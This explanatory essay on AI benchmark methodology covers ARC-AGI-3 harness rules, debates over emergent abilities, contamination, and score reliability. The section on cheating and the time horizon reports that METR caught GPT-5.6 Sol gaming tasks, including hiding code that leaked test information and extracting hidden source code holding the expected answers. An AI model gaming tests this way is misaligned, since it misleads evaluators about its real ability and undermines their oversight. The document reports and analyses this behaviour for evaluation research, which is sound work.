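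The example may not show that such harnesses work only on the games people built them for. The Decoder describes tr87 as a known game and bp35 as an unfamiliar one, but tr87 is not among the three games the researchers were hired to work on. If tr87 was also new to them, their harness transferred to one unseen game but not to another, which would make it unreliable but not limited to the games it was built for.

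The ARC-AGI-3 competition provides stronger evidence on this point, because its entrants never see the games used for scoring. According to Faisal, the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* puts the second team 1.4 points behind. ARC Prize describes competition entries as purpose-built systems running under strict limits on computing. Tufa Labs' entry for an earlier round was a small open model that plays by writing and running code. So systems can be prepared for this *kind* of game and do well on games their developers have never seen, though they may still be useless at anything else.

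Adding tools doesn't guarantee a good score either. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists harnesses tried on the public games, an adapted version of the agent software OpenClaw scored 5.2%, even though it had memory and could run code. ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness", into which its staff put as much of their understanding as they could, scored 95.3%.

### What belongs to the system

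ARC Prize's rule is meant to keep this borrowed understanding off the official leaderboard. It prohibits *task-specific* help, which people design with knowledge of the games under test, and *domain-specific* help, which they design for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. Domain-specific help includes training on thousands of imitation games and choosing tools by hand to suit the format. The benchmark is supposed to measure the intelligence of the AI system, not of the people who prepared it.

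In March, ARC Prize went further and said that official scores would use no harness at all. But a model can't play without one. ARC Prize's minimal harness contained no ideas about the games, but ARC Prize still had to decide what the model could remember.

OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that customers use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Discarding the reasoning therefore puts the model in a situation it was not trained for and its users rarely encounter. The comparison with humans also supports OpenAI's view, because ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

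OpenAI benefits from a method that triples its score, but that is no reason to dismiss the argument. A more serious problem is that outsiders can't inspect the retained reasoning. ARC Prize acknowledges that it doesn't see what the Provider Adapter preserves for Astra, whereas it can read every note a model writes under the standard harness.

ARC Prize still defends the standard harness because it supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. This is reasonable, since a person who knew they were about to lose their memory would take careful notes. But the model has to be told what it will lose. The March prompt stated that the model's entire reply would be carried to the next turn, but did not mention that its private reasoning would be discarded.

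Chollet's response to OpenAI narrowed the dispute. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. Critics had already raised doubts about parity, questioning whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's models had. Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from both harnesses.

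Burnell and colleagues would go further and test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may not be separable, so isolating the model is becoming impractical. Testing the model alone is also less informative, because nobody will use it in that form. But a tool can replace the ability under test. For example, a system with internet access can answer questions about historical events without remembering them. Their protocol therefore gives human participants the same tools.

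That condition would affect another ARC Prize experiment, in which Astra could run its own code in a harness called PRO-LONG. In the maze game tu93, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, plus one that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers could not run code. To compare that performance with people's, a tester would have to recruit programmers and give them a computer.

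The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* technical report gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique applied to GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. A rule that allows only "the model" would have excluded the technique at first and accepted it later. Chollet's distinction between general and purpose-built help avoids this problem because it depends on what the help was made for, not where the software runs.

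The fairest test of a claim that a product has general intelligence uses the whole product with its ordinary settings. If the claim is that one model is better than another, testing both in the same harness removes one difference between them, though it favours whichever model takes better notes. Both kinds of result are useful if the tester publishes enough detail for readers to tell them apart.

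### What to report with a score

A tester can cover the disputed points in six entries, shown here for Astra's best result.

| Entry | What to state | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Whether anyone designed or adjusted the harness for these tasks or this format | General features, not made for the games |
| Memory | What the system keeps between steps, and who can read it | Private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and summaries of older text |
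| Tools | What the system could use, and whether people had the same | No code sandbox; people had none either |
| Settings | The reasoning effort, and the results at other levels | High; the other five scored 96.7% to 98.6% |
| Cost | The total, and any limit on spending | $18,817 for 55 games |
| Tasks | Which tasks were unseen, and whether the format was too | Hidden games in a public format |

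The report should include cost because a spending limit can lower a score. In June, ARC Prize's limit for the semi-private games was $10,000. Opus 4.8 exceeded it, and ARC Prize announced that it would cap spending on each game in future. All 12 of Astra's runs in September cost more than $17,000, so a model tested under the earlier limit had less opportunity to keep playing.

The last entry needs a further test if the claim is about general ability. The tester should freeze the harness, run the same model with and without it on hidden games, and repeat the comparison on a different kind of task, such as diagnosing a fault in a simulated machine. If the harness helps on both, its benefit is probably general. If it helps only with the games, the tester should report it as domain-specific, even if its designers meant it to be general.

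A new benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, could be used for this test. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. Developers who want to show that a harness is general should publish a fixed version of it before the benchmark's format becomes public.

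## Reading a sudden rise in scores

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The two scores alone don't show whether models gained an ability they lacked, or whether the rise came from the scoring rule, from what developers put into the training data, or from a model that found a way to cheat.

### What "emergent" has meant

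*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not predict it. In the paper's graphs, scores stay at the level of guessing and then climb as models get larger. For example, the smaller GPT-3 models almost always failed at three-digit addition, but the one with 13 billion parameters did much better.

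"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" describes a failure that people explained too soon. GPT-3 could not beat chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected a flaw in its design or training method. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, later beat chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the metric. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer is *L* tokens long, the chance of a completely correct answer is roughly

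$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

If a model has probability *p* of getting each part of an answer right, its chance of getting a long answer entirely right stays near zero until *p* is high, then climbs steeply. An exact-match score gives no credit for partly correct answers. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, explains that a sum with one wrong digit scores no better than one that is wildly wrong. Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 32% scores nothing, but it gets full marks if those figures shift to 33% and 31%.

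These two kinds of scoring accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a smooth rise. They also found that small models only seemed to score zero because the tests were too short. A model with a 1% chance of answering each question correctly has about a 37% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

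Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. They thought this explanation was incomplete because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues largely answered this objection by showing that jumps in multiple-choice results for Google's LaMDA models disappeared under a metric that uses the probability the model gives to each option.

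### How steady progress turns into a jump

The same arithmetic applies to agents that work through many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake makes it fail, and mistakes are independent.

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Reliability per step rises by 19 percentage points from the first row to the last, while success on the task rises by 81 points. Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. For example, an agent with 90% reliability per step that notices and repairs half its mistakes has an effective reliability of 95%, which triples its success rate.

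The metric explains the jump here, but the new ability is still real. Someone who wants an agent to file a tax return needs the whole return to be right. 19 correct steps out of 20 may be useless to them, so exact match is the right metric for them, and an agent that succeeds 82% of the time is useful in a way that one that succeeds 1% of the time isn't. The arithmetic shows only that a tester who had recorded the reliability of each step could have predicted the jump.

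Squared action efficiency, the scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3, bends progress in a similar way. Suppose people need 40 actions for a level.

| Agent's actions | Multiple of the human figure | Score | Score without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 4 | 6% | 25% |
| 80 | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 50 | 1.25 | 64% | 80% |

The first improvement saves 80 actions and adds 19 points. The second saves only 30 actions and adds 39 points, so an agent's progress can appear to speed up when it is slowing down. The improvement is real here too, because the agent finishes in fewer actions.

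Squaring the ratios can't explain the rise on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, however. The average of the squared ratios limits how high or low the average of the unsquared ratios could be. Without squaring, the best model in March, which scored 0.50%, could have scored at most about 8%, while GPT-6 Astra would still have scored at least 58% with the standard harness. But both figures count an unfinished level as zero, so we can't tell from them whether the models in March were close to finishing more levels or had not worked out what to do.

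### Changes that are abrupt inside the model

Researchers later found jumps that don't disappear under a smoother metric. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error.

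To illustrate how this produces a jump, suppose 30% of training runs at one model size learn the skill and score 90%, while the rest score zero. At the next size, 60% of runs learn it. The average rises from 27% to 54%, but a developer who trains one model at each size will see only a score of zero or 90% each time. The most likely result is zero at the smaller size and 90% at the larger one.

Zhao and colleagues saw the same split in a language model. They erased part of Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times and each time retrained it on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, some copies scored close to zero because they did not give answers in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Some sudden gains on such exams may therefore come from learning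 the answer format.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of sudden rises inside the network. The researchers used ten training runs at each of five model sizes, with a copy of the model saved every 1,000 steps for most of training. In one task, the model had to repeat a sequence it had just seen. The probability it gave to the right token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, the model acquired new *attention patterns*, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on to predict the next one. When the researchers transplanted these patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy reached most of the later performance. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest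 sizes learned the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the published jumps, but some abilities do arrive abruptly. The newer evidence comes from tiny models and simple tasks (Baherwani's largest model has 410 million weights), and it may not describe how a commercial model learns to plan. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, reasonably suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump survives a different metric, a different subset of the questions and a different prompt, and if somebody can identify the mechanism.

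### Where else a rise can come from

Studies in the emergence debate mostly compared models from the same family on the same test. Two commercial models released six months apart usually differ in much more than size, so a sudden rise in scores from one to the other has more possible explanations.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Contamination: the model saw the questions in training | Compare its score on private questions of equal difficulty |
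| Lookalike training: it practised many tasks of the same kind | Use private tasks of a different kind, or present the old ones in an unfamiliar form |
| A changed set-up | Run the older model in the new set-up |
| Cheating | Read the records, close the loophole and run the task again |
| Real generalisation | Look for gains on tasks that are new in both content and form |

Contamination is the easiest to check, provided the test's designers planned for it. Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025, has 2,500 public questions on academic subjects. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), its makers keep a private set to measure overfitting to the public one. Suppose a model scores 60% on the public questions and 50% on 500 private ones. The ten-point gap is larger than its margin of error, which is about five points, so if the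 two sets are equally hard, the model has probably seen some of the public answers.

An agent with web access can also look up answers during the test. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) explains that the exam's makers tried to prevent this by finding questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, checking them by hand and removing any whose answers were easy to find. They used search models from early 2025, and a stronger agent may well find answers that those missed. The best score in the original paper by Phan and colleagues was 8%, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but with tools. A result without tools would show how much of the rise came from what the model itself knows and can work out.

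### Practising on lookalikes

Private questions don't reveal whether a model was trained on imitations of the test, because such training helps with the private questions as much as with the public ones. The technical report on *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this. A model invents new puzzles in the style of the benchmark and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough that little in a private set of the same type would be new to the model.

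ARC Prize's evidence that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not, comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, which the website shows to people as colours using a fixed key in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the key, yet the model referred to the numbers by their correct colours in its reasoning.

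The model's knowledge of the key is strong evidence that it had seen a lot of ARC material. It is weaker evidence of deliberate training on the puzzles, since ARC-AGI-1 has been public since 2019 and a model could have picked up the key from ordinary web pages. It also doesn't show how much this familiarity raised the score. A tester could estimate that by giving the same puzzles in an unfamiliar notation, such as lists of coordinates. A large fall in the score would suggest that it depended on training with the usual format, unless models without that training find the new notation just as difficult.

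If a benchmark is meant to measure how well a system handles something unfamiliar, a high score is no longer evidence of that once the system has trained on a million puzzles of the same kind. A developer could still fairly say that the model has learned to solve those puzzles, and that students practise on past papers too.

### Scores without a set-up

The effect of harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 scores is unusually well documented. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for *Evaluation Cards*, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the limit on output length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Some of those details may exist in places their software didn't search.

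For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had scored the same pair, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A reader therefore learns very little from a new model's five-point lead over an old one when the two scores come from different sources. The remedy is to rerun the old model under the new conditions, which is impossible once its developer has withdrawn it.

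### Cheating and the time horizon

Cheating made one of the best-known measures of progress unusable for a leading model in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model takes. METR gives a model software tasks ranging from minutes to many hours of human work and fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

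$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 10 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, a model completes 91% of 1-hour tasks, 50% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks. A 10-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can reliably do a day's work.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted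 such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same tasks could therefore be beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or well within it, depending on the scoring rule.

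Each of the three treatments has a drawback. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. Counting them as successes rewards skill at finding loopholes. The problem arises because the horizon is meant to measure an ability, and cheating is a propensity. The best solution would be to fix the loopholes and repeat the tasks, though a model may find new ones. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

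METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Comparing an earlier model's horizon with the 270-hour figure would have shown a sudden leap, caused largely by how the tester counted shortcuts. The comparison is also unreliable if testers catch a smaller share of one model's cheating than of another's, because missed cheating counts as success.

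### When the ability is real

Generalisation is the only plausible explanation for some rises. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that about five years earlier OpenAI celebrated a model that scored 55% on elementary maths problems, compared with 60% for children aged nine to 12. By the autumn of 2026, an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics, and then several hundred other open problems. An unsolved problem has no answer for a model to memorise, and a computer can often check the proof, so contamination and cheating are poor explanations.

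Even so, this rise is evidence only about mathematics. Mint points out that answers in maths are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes in training, and that companies used the subject for this purpose. Models may not improve at the same rate in subjects where answers can't be checked easily. To claim general ability from such a rise, an evaluator needs to find gains in areas the developer did not train for.

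### Why more benchmarks don't add up to generality

Averaging many benchmarks to try to cancel out their individual faults gives most weight to areas where questions are easy to write and mark, because those areas have the most benchmarks. Suppose a suite has eight tests of maths and programming and two of other things. If better training raises scores on the first eight from 60% to 90% and leaves the other two unchanged, the average rises by 24 points, which looks like broad progress even though only maths and programming improved.

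A benchmark also may not measure what its name suggests, and combining scores from many benchmarks with this problem doesn't fix it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles from leading conferences, examined how well language-model benchmarks establish construct validity. They warn that weak links between a task and the ability it claims to test can lead to unsupported scientific claims and misguided policy.

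Psychologists have two standard checks for whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts to 56 AI benchmarks. *Convergent validity* requires scores on tests of the same ability to correlate with each other, and *discriminant validity* requires them to correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. Suppose the scores of many models on two reasoning tests have a correlation of 0.5, but each has a correlation of 0.8 with scores on a vocabulary test. Both reasoning tests then probably depend more on vocabulary than on whatever reasoning they share. High correlations between all benchmarks might reflect a general ability, or just that companies with more computing power and data improve their models at everything they test.

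Totals also hide differences within a single area. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall than Qwen-3.8-Max but lower on colour perception. Counting remained hard for every model, with scores between 4.6% and 27.5%, even as overall scores rose.

Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to replace separate benchmark scores with common scales. They rate each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as reasoning or knowledge of a subject, with levels that start at 0 and mean the same thing on every benchmark. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. METR defines its time horizon similarly, but measures tasks by how long they take humans. If a model reaches level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in scientific knowledge, it will probably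 fail a question that demands level 3 of both, and its profile shows that the reason is insufficient knowledge.

These ratings help explain a rise in scores because they show which demands a new model meets that the old one didn't. They can also show that a "reasoning" benchmark mainly demands knowledge. But people still choose the scales, and a language model assigns the ratings, so its errors affect every profile. Rating existing questions also can't measure abilities those questions don't require, such as choosing an experiment or keeping a goal for a month.

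### Easy questions, asked more than once

A high average can also hide failures on tasks that almost anyone can do. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a benchmark of 544 everyday questions with text or images. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word. In the accompanying paper, Kelly and colleagues (2026) report that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the models had to be consistently right across repeated tries and slight variations of each question, their average was 86%.

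If a model always failed the same 3% of questions and always passed the rest, asking again would not lower its score. Because the score did fall, the models must have sometimes passed and sometimes failed many of the same questions. The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so 86% is not an estimate of reliability in ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

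Small changes of wording can have a similar effect. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four older models on the same questions in seven equivalent wordings, with five tries for each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, rewording a question changed whether the answer was right more often than repeating it. On one test of truthfulness, Qwen-3 8B's results differed in 6.6% of comparisons between repeats and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. A tester who repeats only one wording will therefore tend to overestimate reliability.

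These small failures compound when an agent has to complete many steps. If an agent is 97% reliable at each step of a 20-step job, about as reliable as the best models' single answers on Humanity's First Exam, it will finish without a mistake only 54% of the time.
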